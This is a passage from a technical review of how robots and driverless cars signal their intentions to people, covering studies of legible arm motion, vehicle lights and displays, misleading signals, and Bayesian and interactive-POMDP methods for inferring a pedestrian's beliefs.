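A more basic difficulty is that the score has no natural stopping point. In the two-goal example, suppose the robot first drives to (−5, 1.6), four metres to the side of the left goal. With the heavier weight, the model gives the left goal a probability of 0.995, higher than for the modest detour, although the trip is 2.4 times as long as it needs to be. An observer might well conclude that the robot was broken or going somewhere else entirely. The model can't predict that reaction, because its list contains only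 two goals and the wasted distance cancels out of their probabilities. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that with the cost they actually used, the square of the speed added up over the movement, the optimiser can keep making the path less predictable without limit.

Their remedy was a trust region, which is a cap on the cost of the path:

C(path) ≤ β

Within the cap, the optimiser makes the path as legible as it can. Once it reaches the cap, it can change the path only in ways that don't raise the cost further. β has to be set through experiments with people, because the formula doesn't show where it stops being right.

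Dragan and Srinivasa looked for that point with videos of a dot moving towards one of two goals. They made seven versions, the predictable path and six others whose β values doubled from 10 up to 320, and showed each participant one. The dot moved slowly, over 28 seconds, so reaction times hardly mattered. Removing careless or incomplete answers left 297 results. Every path with a β of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the predictable one, and average legibility was highest at a β of 40.

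They had expected legibility to fall again at the highest settings, but it did not fall significantly. The individual answers suggested why. With very exaggerated paths, people either guessed right at the start or waited until the end, so the measure missed whatever confusion there was in between. In a follow-up study, the researchers showed 90 people exactly half of the movement and asked for a guess and a confidence rating. Both the success rate and the confidence were higher at 40 than at zero or 320. (The paper gives p = 0.45 for the difference in confidence between 40 and 320, but the test statistic printed beside it, 2.43 with 57 degrees of freedom, would be significant at the usual 0.05 level.)

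The clearest result was that people reported a much stronger belief at 320 than at 40 that the dot was going to neither goal. So the planner worked as designed inside the trust region, but well outside it some people stopped believing that the dot was going to one of the listed goals, which the planner's calculation assumes. The value of 40 applies to one dot in one scene, and a robot arm in a kitchen would need its own value.

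### Working next to the arm

Working next to a robot is very different from watching a dot. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) had 18 people fill tea orders alongside the robot HERB. For each order, the robot reached for one of several coloured cups while the participant collected the ingredients for that colour. The participant could wait until the robot had the cup, or infer the colour earlier from the arm's motion.

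Each participant did the task with three kinds of motion. Predictable motion went efficiently to the cup, and legible motion exaggerated the approach. Functional motion came from a common type of planner that tries random arm positions until it finds a collision-free route, which tends to produce odd twists and turns. The researchers generated several functional routes and chose the least legible, so the comparison is harsher on functional motion than it would be with an average route.

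The main measurements come from an order in which the possible cups stood close together. People took 33 per cent less time to work out the right cup with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster with legible motion. Functional motion was much slower than either. When the cups stood further apart, legible and predictable motion did equally well, as the model would suggest, because a straight reach is clear enough at that spacing.

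Guessing the robot's goal earlier did not clearly shorten the task. Fifteen people finished sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, but the average difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). The videos showed that some participants guessed correctly early on but didn't quite trust their guess, so they hesitated and looked back at the robot to check.

Twelve of the 18 preferred legible motion overall. They also tended to rate it as more predictable, although it was less predictable by the formula. Dragan and colleagues suspected that people were treating motion that was easy to work with as motion they had expected. Sixteen other people, who took part online and had no task to do, imagined the reach first and then compared videos. About 70 per cent chose the predictable motion as the closer match to what they had imagined. Asking people afterwards what they had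 expected of a robot may therefore be unreliable, at least when they have just worked with it successfully.

Another finding, more relevant to safety, is that people didn't stay away from the arm when they couldn't tell where it was going. Dragan and colleagues had expected them to wait for the arm to finish when its motion was erratic. Some leaned back or reached around it, but they generally worked while it was still moving, and their main complaint was that it was hard to coordinate with. The researchers suggest that being in a laboratory may have made people trust the robot too much.

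### When a straight line does as well

Other experiments cast doubt on whether exaggeration is the best way to make a goal clear. *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions* (Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier study in which straight motions conveyed intent better than curved ones. It also summarizes *Evaluating intent-expressive robot arm motion* (Bodden, Rakita and colleagues, 2016), which compared several designs for arm movements. According to that summary, no design was best overall, and simpler or straighter motions could be as expressive as exaggerated ones, depending on how human-like the robot was.

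Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as straight. When a robot arm takes the shortest route through its joint angles, its hand usually moves in an arc, so a path that is efficient for the arm can look roundabout to a person. If the hand instead travels in a straight line across the room, people can extend the line in their heads. In the two-goal example, the first leg of the detour points two metres to the left of the left goal, so an observer who extends that line would expect the robot to miss.

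Kebüde and colleagues filmed 14 volunteers reaching for one of two bottles, both normally and while trying to make their choice clear to someone across the table. Half did the normal reaches first. When trying to be clear, the volunteers took 750 milliseconds instead of 650 and opened their hand to its widest earlier in the movement. Many also changed their grip, for example by taking the far bottle from the top. They seldom exaggerated the path of their reach, and did so mainly when one bottle was partly behind the other.

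The researchers then gave these habits to a simulated arm in every combination and showed the 96 videos to 30 people. The score was the fraction of the video that had played when the person guessed correctly, or 1 for a wrong guess, so lower is better. The average was 0.533 with none of the habits. Exaggeration alone made it worse, at 0.629, while all four habits together gave the best result, 0.444. Slower movement and a change of grip, without exaggeration, did nearly as well at 0.460.

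This is evidence against exaggeration as a general method, but less direct evidence against optimised exaggeration, because Kebüde and colleagues modelled the exaggerated paths on one volunteer's movements rather than calculating them from an observer model. They also point out that the videos had a single camera angle with poor depth, and that the arm always bent sideways. Slower movements may also have had an advantage, because reaction time takes up a smaller fraction of a longer video.

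*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found no clear benefit from legibility in a study with a real robot arm. Sixty people supervised the arm as it placed coloured shapes in matching holes. Each person watched 64 placements and could grab the arm and redirect it if it seemed to be heading for the wrong place. The arm moved legibly, predictably or misleadingly, and was set to fail either a quarter or three quarters of the time.

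Legible motion had no significant effect on how accurately people told failures from successes, and the researchers found no evidence that it led to earlier corrections, even though it should have helped people spot a mistake sooner. With the more reliable robot, people who stepped in did so with about 16 per cent of the path left when the motion was legible and 14 per cent when it was predictable. With the unreliable robot, they waited until about 4 or 5 per cent was left for both kinds of motion.

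The robot's track record mattered more. People failed to correct 11 per cent of the unreliable robot's mistakes and only 3 per cent of the reliable one's, perhaps because they gave a clumsy robot the benefit of the doubt. Each of the six conditions had only 10 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect of legibility. Participants also had no particular reason to act early, whereas people in the tea task needed to know the goal early to get on with their own work. Even so, the study suggests that people don't always use the information in a robot's motion.

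### Newer planners

Most work since then has aimed to improve the observer model or the planner built on it, and much of it relies less on human participants.

Since people differ in what they expect, the observer model could be learned from data. Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *SLOT-V*, trained a neural network to score how well each position along a path fits each possible goal. The software adds up each goal's scores along the path and converts the totals into probabilities. The training data could in principle be people's guesses from ordinary user studies, but here the labels came from four hand-written formulas, including Dragan and Srinivasa's, applied to random movements of a simulated arm. The network imitated the formulas closely, even in scenes with new positions and numbers of goals. It could plausibly learn a real observer's expectations too, but the experiments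 did not test this with people.

The standard model also assumes that the observer sees the whole movement, but a restaurant customer may see a robot waiter only as it comes round the last table. In *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni designed a planner that puts the part of the route that reveals the robot's goal where a particular customer can see it. They tested it in an online study in which 300 people watched first-person videos of restaurant scenes.

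*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) extends the problem to several observers, each of whom sees a different part of the floor. The robot may be meant to hide its goal from some of them. In one example, an observer could see only one region. The route that would have been most legible to someone with a full view scored 0.333 for this observer, worse than a straight line at 0.440, because it curved out of sight. A route planned for the observer's actual view scored 0.452. The gain over the straight line is tiny because staying in view for longer also meant heading more towards the wrong goals.

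These scores come from the standard observer model, not from human observers. The routes were again exaggerated, and they became more extreme as the optimiser ran for longer, from 80 rounds to 1,000. The method has no trust region, and the researchers list its need for careful tuning as a limitation.

Another approach lets the user choose how clearly a robot's motion reveals its goal. Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) did this in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, using diffusion models, which refine random noise step by step into an output. They generated a wide variety of curved paths to a goal, ranked them by legibility, and labelled each from −1 (as ambiguous as possible) through 0 (predictable) to 1 (as legible as possible). They trained one model to draw a path for any requested number and another to turn the path into robot actions.

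In simulated reaching tests with two possible targets, the method at its most legible setting roughly matched an earlier diffusion planner that could produce only maximally legible motion. Turning the setting up made the paths steadily clearer by the researchers' own score. That score assumes another observer, who judges each goal by how close the robot is to it and ignores the robot's speed. A setting of 0.5 is defined in the software, but nobody yet knows how clear the resulting motion is to a person, and Shi and colleagues leave tests with human participants to future work.

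Persiani and Hellström apply the idea to whole plans, such as the order in which a robot visits rooms or delivers packages. Their method uses an existing planner to generate up to 200 different plans that reach the goal. It works out what an observer would infer after each step by comparing the best plan that fits the actions so far with the best plan overall. It then scores each plan by its average legibility minus a penalty for length, and picks the plan with the highest score.

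They make the comparison using the robot's estimate of how the observer pictures the task. In their example, a commander outside a building follows a rescue robot on a map that lacks the obstacles the robot has found. A detour round rubble would look to the commander like a move towards another room, so the robot should take a route that makes sense on the commander's map, even if it has to cross some obstacles.

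Without the length penalty, the chosen plans were on average 1.54 times as legible as the shortest ones and 2.09 times as long. In a block-stacking task they were about six times as long, because pointless loops of actions could raise the score. A strong penalty removed the extra length but also nearly all of the gain, leaving plans only 1 per cent more legible than the shortest. The penalty serves much the same purpose as the trust region, and is just as hard to set correctly without asking people. Persiani and Hellström tested their method on nine standard planning problems and left human judgements to later work.

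### What the experiments measured

The studies with people mostly measure how soon participants infer the robot's goal, how often they are right, and how smoothly they work with the robot. Cohen, Shimizu and colleagues (2026) likewise asked people to predict a four-legged robot's next action from expressive motion, lights, text or sound, but the participants watched short videos, so the robot could not hurt them. Wang and colleagues used a real arm, with an experimenter near an emergency stop, and measured the timing and quality of corrections. None of the experiments described here used injuries or near misses as an outcome.

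The tea study comes closest to measuring safety, but only as participants perceived it. They rated how safe they felt next to the robot and how confident they were that it would not hit them, on a scale that also covered general comfort. Legible and predictable motion scored the same on that scale, even though legible motion revealed the goal a third faster.

Faster inference could still prevent accidents, because it gives people more time to get out of the way. But people can also use that time to start moving sooner, as they did in the tea study, where they began collecting ingredients while the arm was still in motion, as intended. Clearer motion can keep a pedestrian on the kerb by showing them a second earlier that a car will not stop. It can also convince them sooner that the car will stop, so they step out while it is still further away and moving faster, which makes things worse if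 the car then fails to stop. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to record what people do after they form the belief, and how close they come to being hit.

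## Lights, displays and braking as signals of intent

A pedestrian watching a driverless car approach may want to know whether software is driving it, whether the car has noticed them, whether it will give way, and where it is going. The car's path helps mostly with the last question. For the others, engineers have proposed lamps, screens, sounds, projections and animated eyes. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) reviews 620 publications on such signals and counts 163 on lamps and 153 on screens. It also counts 88 on what people can learn from a car's own motion, such as its braking.

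People can easily mistake the answer to one of these questions for the answer to another. For example, a pedestrian at the kerb may see a lamp that signals only that the car has noticed them, and act as if it meant the car will stop.

### Braking and position in the lane

The car in the crosswalk example is 30 metres away and moving at 10 metres per second. To stop at the crosswalk with even braking, it has to brake at 1.7 m/s², so after one second its speed is 8.3 metres per second. If it is only slowing for the bend, at 1 m/s², its speed after one second is 9 metres per second. The pedestrian has to notice a difference of 0.7 metres per second in the speed of a car coming almost straight at them.

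If the yielding car brakes at 3 m/s² instead, the difference after one second is 2 metres per second, three times as large. A car can therefore brake to signal its intent as well as to stop. But braking that hard all the way would stop it 13 metres short of the crosswalk, so it would have to ease off and roll forward, which could make it look as if it were no longer yielding. Harder braking also gives a driver behind, who may not see the pedestrian, less time to react.

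Harder braking doesn't make intent clear either. In the virtual-reality experiment by Lee and colleagues, yielding and joining a queue differed in speed by 0.9 metres per second after one second of braking, but people still couldn't reliably tell them apart.

Position in the lane is probably harder to interpret. A car that moves towards the kerb may be about to turn, park or pick someone up. One that moves away may be giving a pedestrian more room as it passes, but the pedestrian could mistake this for an invitation to cross. Google's car in Mountain View was on the right of its lane in order to turn, but moved back towards the middle just before it hit the bus.

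### Lamps, screens and sounds

The simplest lamp is a marker lamp, which shows only that software is driving. It addresses mode confusion, which is uncertainty about whether a human or a machine is in control. In an online study of 59 people, *Effects of Mode Distinction, User Visibility, and Vehicle Appearance on Mode Confusion*, Colley, Hummler and Rukzio found that marking the automated mode helped, as did a conspicuous sensor on the car. A pedestrian who has heard that driverless cars are cautious might still wrongly take the lamp to mean that the car is certain to stop.

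Screens can show more specific messages, either instructions to the pedestrian, such as "Walk", or descriptions of what the car is doing, such as "Braking". Pedestrians sometimes prefer instructions, but the reviews that Tran and colleagues surveyed mostly favour descriptions, because an instruction that suits one pedestrian may be wrong for the person next to them. Lights don't require a shared language, but people have to learn what abstract patterns mean.

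Cohen and colleagues compared several of these signals on their four-legged robot in *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026). Each of 210 people watched ten clips and predicted the robot's next action by choosing from six options.

| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Body movement, such as leaning into a turn | 44% |
| Lights | 58% |
| Speech | 82% |
| Text | 88% |

With no signal, people did no better than random guessing. The high score for text is not very surprising, because the text named the action ("turning left") and participants had seen a diagram of the signals beforehand. More worryingly, people can be fairly sure of a robot's next move when they have almost no basis for it. On a seven-point scale, they rated their confidence at about 4.7 with no signal and 4.2 with body movement, although they were right three times as often with body movement.

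Much of the evidence on lights concerns which signals people like. In *External Human-Machine Interface on Delivery Robots* (2021), people gave a pair of flashing light strips an average rating of 5.7 and a single flashing strip 2.5. These ratings are useful to designers, but people can like a signal that misleads them about what the robot will do.

Sounds reach people who are looking at a phone or facing the other way, but everyone else nearby hears them too, and a pedestrian who hears "turning left" may not know which machine it came from. A horn is even more ambiguous, since drivers use it to warn people, to complain and sometimes to tell others to go ahead. Tran and colleagues note that street noise can drown sounds out, and that they could become confusing if many vehicles used them.

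### Arrows on the floor

A robot in a corridor can project its planned route on to the floor. Hetherington (2021) compared projected arrows with flashing lights in an online study of 229 people, who watched videos of a mobile robot. The signals showed the robot's path, its goal or both, and the robot moved in several different ways. Participants did not find it socially acceptable for the robot to give no signal, and in most conditions they found the arrows more acceptable than the lights. Acceptance could matter a good deal in places such as shopping centres, but because participants only watched videos, the study did not test whether the signals help people keep out of a robot's way.

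Other experiments have measured outcomes closer to safety. In one described in *Projecting Robot Navigation Paths* (2021), people usually recognised quickly where a robot was heading as it avoided traffic cones in a hallway. In another, a projection encouraged people to take a safer route.

An arrow shows where the robot plans to go, but not necessarily when, or whether it will stop if someone is in the way. A person could treat it like a painted lane and assume everywhere outside it is safe. Bright sunlight can wash the arrow out, and people or furniture can hide part of it.

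### When the display is wrong

Researchers can find out how much people rely on a signal by making it fail. Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, did this with 60 people in a room-sized simulator at the University of Leeds. In each of 50 trials, a virtual car came round a corner at 30 miles per hour (48 km/h), and the participant decided whether to cross. A pulsing white band of light around the car meant it was giving way.

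Through the first 36 trials the band was completely reliable. It came on 18 times, and each time the car gave way. In the next trial it came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept going and arrived less than three seconds later. Thirty-five per cent of the participants walked on to the road. Some of those who started walking noticed in time that the car wasn't slowing and stepped back, but others were more than a metre into the road when it hit them. (The researchers had already excluded seven people who often walked in front of cars that showed no light at all.)

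The participants had good reason to trust the light. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula, estimates reliability from a track record by adding one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials, then dividing the first by the second. For 18 successes out of 18, it gives 19/20, or 95 per cent. After the failure and six more correct signals, it gives 25/27, or 93 per cent, so it was not unreasonable for their trust to recover soon after the failure, as the researchers found. The mistake was to step in front of a moving car when there was an estimated 5 per cent chance that it wouldn't stop, and waiting another second would have shown whether it was braking.

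Some people did learn to wait for the car to brake. For half the participants, the band normally came on a second before the car began to brake, and for the others a second after. When the band failed again at the end of the experiment, nobody in the early-signal group was on the road as the car passed, but some people in the other group were. Kaleefathullah and colleagues had expected the opposite, and they suggest that the early signal gave people time to learn to check it against the car's motion.

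*Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz, 2019) reports an apparently more reassuring result from virtual reality. The car showed a green walking figure when it would stop and a yellow hand when it wouldn't. Eighteen people each encountered it 12 times, and for nine of them the display was wrong in the ninth trial. Some of the nine saw the green figure on a car that kept going, the others saw the yellow hand on a car that stopped, and all of them waited.

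Only four or five people saw the dangerous combination. If each had a 35 per cent chance of stepping out, as in Leeds, there would be a 12 to 18 per cent chance that none of them did, so the two experiments don't really conflict. The people who waited in front of a stopped car said they did so because of the yellow hand. Perhaps people cross only when the display and the car's motion agree, but the other 207 trials can't test this because the two agreed in all of them.

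People's ratings of safety and trust fell sharply in the ninth trial and recovered in the tenth. Afterwards, seven of the nine said the car had behaved as expected. Holländer and colleagues see the quick recovery as a possible sign of overtrust. Their statistical comparison of the two groups is less helpful because it averages all 12 trials. On that average, the group that saw the fault felt safer (4.31 against 3.88 on a five-point scale).

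### Is motion enough?

Some researchers think that cars hardly need displays. Pedestrians judge cars mainly by their speed and distance, and Tran and colleagues describe trials in which these cues still largely worked when the driver was hidden to make the car look empty. Critics also argue that displays compete for pedestrians' limited attention and encourage overreliance. The Leeds experiment gives some support to both arguments. A third of participants relied on the light when they shouldn't have, and the other two thirds waited even though it had never been wrong.

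Supporters of displays reply that motion is often ambiguous, and the traffic-light experiment by Lee and colleagues shows that it is. But the experiment also shows how an extra signal can make things worse, because the car had flashed its headlights in most of the collisions.

People seem to benefit from the signal when it is true. In the Leeds study, pedestrians entered the road earlier when a yielding car's light band was on than when it was off, and those who got the early signal set off even earlier. They also reported more trust and felt less at risk. Tran and colleagues found broad agreement among earlier reviews that displays make encounters safer and more efficient, but much of the strongest evidence comes from virtual reality, and tests with physical prototypes have given more mixed results.

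Tran and colleagues considered a meta-analysis, which would normally help to settle the question, but gave up the idea because studies used the same names for different measures, took place in very different settings and often left out effect sizes. They classed only 14 of the 563 papers that focused on external displays as dealing with malfunctions, misleading signals or overtrust, and 10 as dealing with deployed or road-tested vehicles. Even a successful meta-analysis would therefore mostly have shown how people respond to working displays when they are in no physical danger from a car.

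The evidence so far suggests that displays help when motion is ambiguous, mainly by saving time, but none of these experiments shows that they prevent collisions. A display is most useful before the car starts to slow, because it gives the pedestrian information that the motion doesn't yet contain. This also means the pedestrian can't yet check the display against the car's motion. If the light comes on a second before braking, a car going 30 miles per hour travels about 13 metres before it starts to brake.

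This makes the position of Pagliarani and colleagues fairly convincing. They argue that a robot should show what it will do mainly through its motion, and that other signals should clarify motion that is still ambiguous, not make up for behaviour that nobody can understand. Either kind of signal can fail if people aren't paying attention, a concern that *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) raises about robots in stations and airports. It applies to lights too, since some people in the Leeds pilot tests didn't notice the original light band and the researchers had to make it brighter.

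One compromise would be a front brake lamp wired to the brakes. It couldn't light up unless the car was braking, so it would have stayed dark when the band in Leeds gave its false signal. It would still light up when the car slowed for the bend beyond the crosswalk, so it would help people notice the braking, but they wouldn't know the reason for it.

### True signals that mislead

A working display can still give someone a false belief. Suppose one pedestrian is waiting 15 metres ahead of the car and another 35 metres ahead. The car brakes evenly from 10 metres per second to stop for the farther one, and displays "Stopping". The message is true, but the car passes the nearer pedestrian at 7.6 metres per second (27 km/h). If that person thought the message was meant for them, they may already be in the road.

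Kaleefathullah and colleagues point out that this would look much like the failure in their experiment. They suggest teaching pedestrians that a signal may be for someone else, but the lesson would not reach every child or visitor. A display could instead show where the car will stop, for instance with a line projected on the road. It could also aim its message in one direction, but two people standing side by side would both still see it.

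A signal can also become false a second after it appears, because robots often revise their planned route as people move around them. In Hetherington's study, the signals could lag or flash when the path changed. Smoothing the arrow would reduce the flashing, but the arrow would then show an old plan for longer.

Braking signals that a car intends to stop and also slows it, so a pedestrian who believes the signal is in less danger if the car then drives on. Suppose a car 20 metres away displays "Stopping" but continues at 10 metres per second. It arrives two seconds later, when a pedestrian who set off as the message appeared, at a normal walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, has covered only 2.8 metres of a 3.5-metre lane. If the car had already slowed to 5 metres per second at that distance and then accelerated at 2 m/s², it would take 2.6 seconds to arrive, and the pedestrian would just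 get across.

On a road with several lanes, people may also assume that one car's signal applies to the others. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, a virtual reality study in which 45 people aged 20 to 28 had to cross two lanes of slow automated cars. The cars displayed nothing, a description ("Braking" or "Driving") or an instruction ("Walk" or "Stop"). The table gives the average wait before crossing, in seconds.

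| Cars in the near lane | Far lane: no display | Far lane: description | Far lane: instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 11.7 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Description | 8.9 | 15.0 | 14.2 |
| Instruction | 7.6 | 13.4 | 13.6 |

Displays in one lane made people cross sooner, but displays in both lanes made them wait longer than no displays did. Most such experiments have used a single car, so they could show a benefit that disappears once every car has a display.

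The top row is the most interesting for safety because people started crossing the near lane about two seconds sooner when only the cars in the far lane had displays, which gave no information about the near lane. This may be partly reasonable, since people had to cross both lanes and knew more about one of them. But Ye and colleagues also looked for people who had been misled, meaning that they spent less time looking at and waiting for the cars that weren't yielding than was normal in comparable trials without the misleading display. The main cause was a display on a yielding car in the lane that the person wasn't yet dealing with, and instructions misled people more often than descriptions did. These shorter times are indirect evidence about belief, because someone who has judged the gap correctly may also look only briefly at a car.

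### What robotaxis show and what the rules allow

Robotaxi companies use far fewer signals than researchers have proposed. Waymo has one of the larger sets, according to Tran and colleagues, whose survey runs to late 2025. In 2020 it added a roof display to help passengers find their car. By 2023 the display also had icons for pedestrians crossing and for passengers getting in or out, and it could warn cyclists that a door was about to open. The cars can also address emergency workers through external speakers, and in 2025 they gained legally required reversing beeps. Amazon's Zoox uses coloured lights and ordinary indicators. In China, Baidu's Apollo and Pony.ai rely mainly on the car's motion and have no publicly documented displays in wide use, while WeRide uses a conventional horn.

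A driver behind a Waymo who can see the pedestrian icon can tell why the car has stopped. That might prevent some rear-end crashes, but years after the icons appeared, other vehicles were still running into Waymos that had stopped to yield.

Few binding rules deal specifically with how automated vehicles should signal to people outside. Singapore was the only country in the survey with an enacted automated-vehicle law that lets the authorities impose such requirements, and that law covers trials. China had published a draft national standard for marker lamps but had not finalized it by late 2025. In the United States, the standards body SAE International has a recommended practice for these lamps, J3134, which is not legally binding. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has also published guidance on communicating with people outside the vehicle, and has a separate project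 for delivery robots on pavements.

Older lighting rules impose firmer limits. The US standard for vehicle lamps, FMVSS 108, restricts their colours, positions, brightness and flashing patterns, so a manufacturer can't simply add a new light that means "I am giving way". Mercedes-Benz has obtained approval for turquoise marker lamps that show when its automated system is driving. UN Regulation No. 149, on road-illumination lamps, allows cars to project only white symbols but doesn't specify their shapes. UN working groups on automated vehicles and on lighting could develop common requirements.

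National rules have so far focused on signals that show a vehicle is automated. These may help a police officer who needs to know whether anyone is driving, but they don't tell a pedestrian whether the car will stop. Companies that want to signal that a car is yielding have to choose their own symbols within the lighting rules, and a pedestrian who has learned one company's symbols may misread another's. Holländer and colleagues called for an agreed set of safety signals in 2019.

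## Estimating what the person believes

A car's software has to detect a pedestrian's false belief before correcting it. No sensor measures belief, but cameras can record what the pedestrian does, which depends partly on what the pedestrian expects. Someone who is sure the car will stop tends to keep walking, while someone who doubts it may slow down at the kerb. Software can infer the belief from this behaviour, much as an observer infers a robot's goal from its motion.

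### Four steps

The software starts with a list of candidate beliefs, such as "90 per cent sure the car is stopping" and "10 per cent sure the car is stopping". It gives each candidate a weight, which is its estimate of the probability that the person holds that belief.

It then works out how the robot's last action should have changed each belief. If the car has just slowed, a pedestrian who was watching should now think it is more likely to stop. An observer model, like the formula for inferring a goal from a path, can give the size of the change.

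Next, the software predicts how a person with each of these updated beliefs would act. Finally, it looks at what the person actually did and shifts weight towards the candidates that predicted it. All four steps fit into one equation:

w_new(b′) = P(u | b′, x) · Σ_b P(b′ | b, a, x) · w(b) / Z

Here b is a belief the person might have held before the robot's action a, b′ is a belief they might hold after it, x is the physical scene, and u is what the person did. The old weights are w(b), and Z makes the new weights add up to one. The sum carries out the second step, and P(u | b′, x) is the prediction from the third step.

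### One hesitation, in numbers

Elayan and Kontar (2025), in *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior*, looked for hesitant pedestrians in overhead video of four junctions in Washington, DC. They counted a hesitation when someone walked forward, slowed for several frames and then sped up again while a left-turning vehicle was within 15 metres. They found 23 hesitations, 9 of which involved automated cars. In several cases the pedestrian began slowing just as the automated car entered the junction, and kept slowing although the car did nothing sudden. Elayan and Kontar suggest that these pedestrians saw no braking and took this as a sign that the car would not yield.

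A car's software could use the car's slowing as evidence of what a pedestrian believes, without waiting for the pedestrian to speed up again. Suppose a pedestrian is walking towards the kerb as the car slows gently for the bend, and the software considers three possible beliefs, that a stop is 90, 50 or 10 per cent likely. Suppose also that a car that is going to stop is one and a half times as likely to slow like this as a car that isn't. By Bayes' rule, a pedestrian who notices the slowing should raise their estimate from 90 to 93 per cent, from 50 to 60, or from 10 to 14.

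Then the pedestrian slows down too.

| Pedestrian's belief in a stop | Weight before | Chance that this person slows | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 60% | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| 14% | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.44 |

The software calculates the last column by multiplying the two columns before it and dividing each product by the sum of the products, 0.36. Its average estimate of how strongly the pedestrian expects a stop falls from 67 per cent to 44 per cent, so the pedestrian now looks less likely to step out.

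The numbers in the table are invented. The chances of slowing would be the hardest to measure, because researchers would have to watch many pedestrians whose beliefs they already knew.

### Watching the person as well as the robot

Some methods stop after the second step. Persiani and Hellström's legible planner works out what an observer should infer from the robot's actions and needs no outside input once it is running. Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, call this an open-loop model. It works only if the designers know what the person believed at the start and has seen since. If the person looks away for a moment, the estimate can go wrong, and nothing the person does will correct it.

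Brooks and Szafir tried to infer people's beliefs about a robot from their actions. They recruited 102 people online to move a character across a grid without hitting a virtual robot. The robot stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed goal or chased the participant. Before each set of trials, the researchers explained how the robot would move and repeated the explanation until the participant could predict its next move in a test question. They therefore knew what each participant believed and could check whether their software could infer it from the participant's moves.

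The software assumed that people are more likely to choose moves with a higher expected reward, given how they think the robot will behave. People's moves carried information about their beliefs, but the inference was noisy. A pedestrian at a crosswalk would be a harder case. The participants' beliefs were true. The method also assumes that beliefs don't change during an encounter, so it leaves out the second step.

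People's goals also affect how they move. Someone who walks far around a robot arm may expect it to swing out, or may just be heading for a door on that side. With Brooks and Szafir's equations, a robot can weigh every combination of belief and goal, but it must then infer both from the same few movements.

### A model with another agent inside it

When a robot chooses its next action, it also has to plan for how that action will change the person's belief. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first appeared in 2005) sets out a general way to do this, called the interactive POMDP.

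A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) describes an agent that can't see the state of the world directly. The agent keeps a probability for each possible state, updates these probabilities after each observation, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward over time. An ordinary POMDP treats other people as noise, for example a fixed chance that somebody steps into the road. The interactive version adds a model of the other agent, including its beliefs, to the state. In one possible state, the car is 30 metres away, the pedestrian is at the kerb, and the pedestrian is 90 per cent sure that the car will stop.

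Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that no agent can directly observe or alter another agent's model, so the car can change the pedestrian's belief only by doing something the pedestrian perceives. Their update follows the same four steps but also sums over everything the other agent might have observed. In the simpler equation above, P(b′ | b, a, x) includes the uncertainty about what the other agent observed.

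The pedestrian may in turn have beliefs about what the car expects, and this nesting of beliefs could continue forever, so researchers stop at some level. A level-0 agent considers only the physical world. A level-1 agent also models a level-0 agent, and a level-2 agent models a level-1 agent. A car that estimates what a pedestrian believes about the car reasons at level 2.

Even two levels require a lot of computation. Suppose the car can only stop or drive on, and everyone rounds probabilities to the nearest 10 per cent. The pedestrian then has 11 possible beliefs about what the car will do. The car estimates which one the pedestrian holds by assigning a probability to each, and there are 184,756 ways to do this. A third level would require a probability for each of those 184,756 possible estimates.

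Planning adds to the computation because the number of possible plans grows with the number of beliefs the agent might hold in future, as *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) explains. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi calculate that with up to M models at each level, solving the problem to level *l* means solving on the order of M to the power *l* ordinary POMDPs, and even one of those is intractable in general.

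*Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) assumes that the environment is fully observable, so computation grows only linearly with the number of reasoning levels. The assumption fails when, for example, a parked van hides a pedestrian.

Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, replace the explicit calculation with training. They train simulated partners to adapt to simple robots with fixed behaviour, then freeze those partners and train the final robot to work with any of them. A neural network compresses the history of each interaction into a list of numbers that guides the robot's choices. They tested the method in a cooking game in which two players must settle on one of three recipes without talking. The trained agent succeeded more often than earlier methods, including in a study with 25 people, and it learned when to wait and when to take the initiative. But none of the numbers in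 the list is labelled as the partner's belief, so an engineer can't read directly from it how likely a pedestrian thinks the robot is to stop.

### A learner that models its teacher

*What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) uses the interactive POMDP to track beliefs explicitly, but not to plan. A simple scoring rule chooses what the agent says next.

They tested this with a virtual learner. Each participant taught it a rule by sorting cards into two bins, for example red cards in one, blue cards in the other and green cards in either. After each card, the learner made a statement about the rule, such as "I think the Class is Shape." Participants ended the session when they were certain the learner knew the rule, and earned a bonus of up to a dollar for not taking too long.

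Here, the teacher's false beliefs are about what the learner knows. Someone teaching the colour rule may keep sorting red and blue cards and conclude that the learner has understood, even though the cards so far would also fit a rule about shape. The learner keeps several models of its teacher, some with biases like this one, and gives more weight to those that predict the teacher's cards. If it estimates that the teacher is wrong enough about what it knows, it adds a correction. In one example, it says that the teacher seems to want it to know the class is shape, but that the class could still be fill.

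The researchers recruited 35 people and analysed the results of 30, each of whom taught three versions of the learner. One version used the second-order model. The other two had no model of the teacher and sometimes made two statements about their own uncertainty, so that all three versions gave a similar amount of feedback. One of these two made the paired statements when the second-order model would have made a correction, and the other made them at random times.

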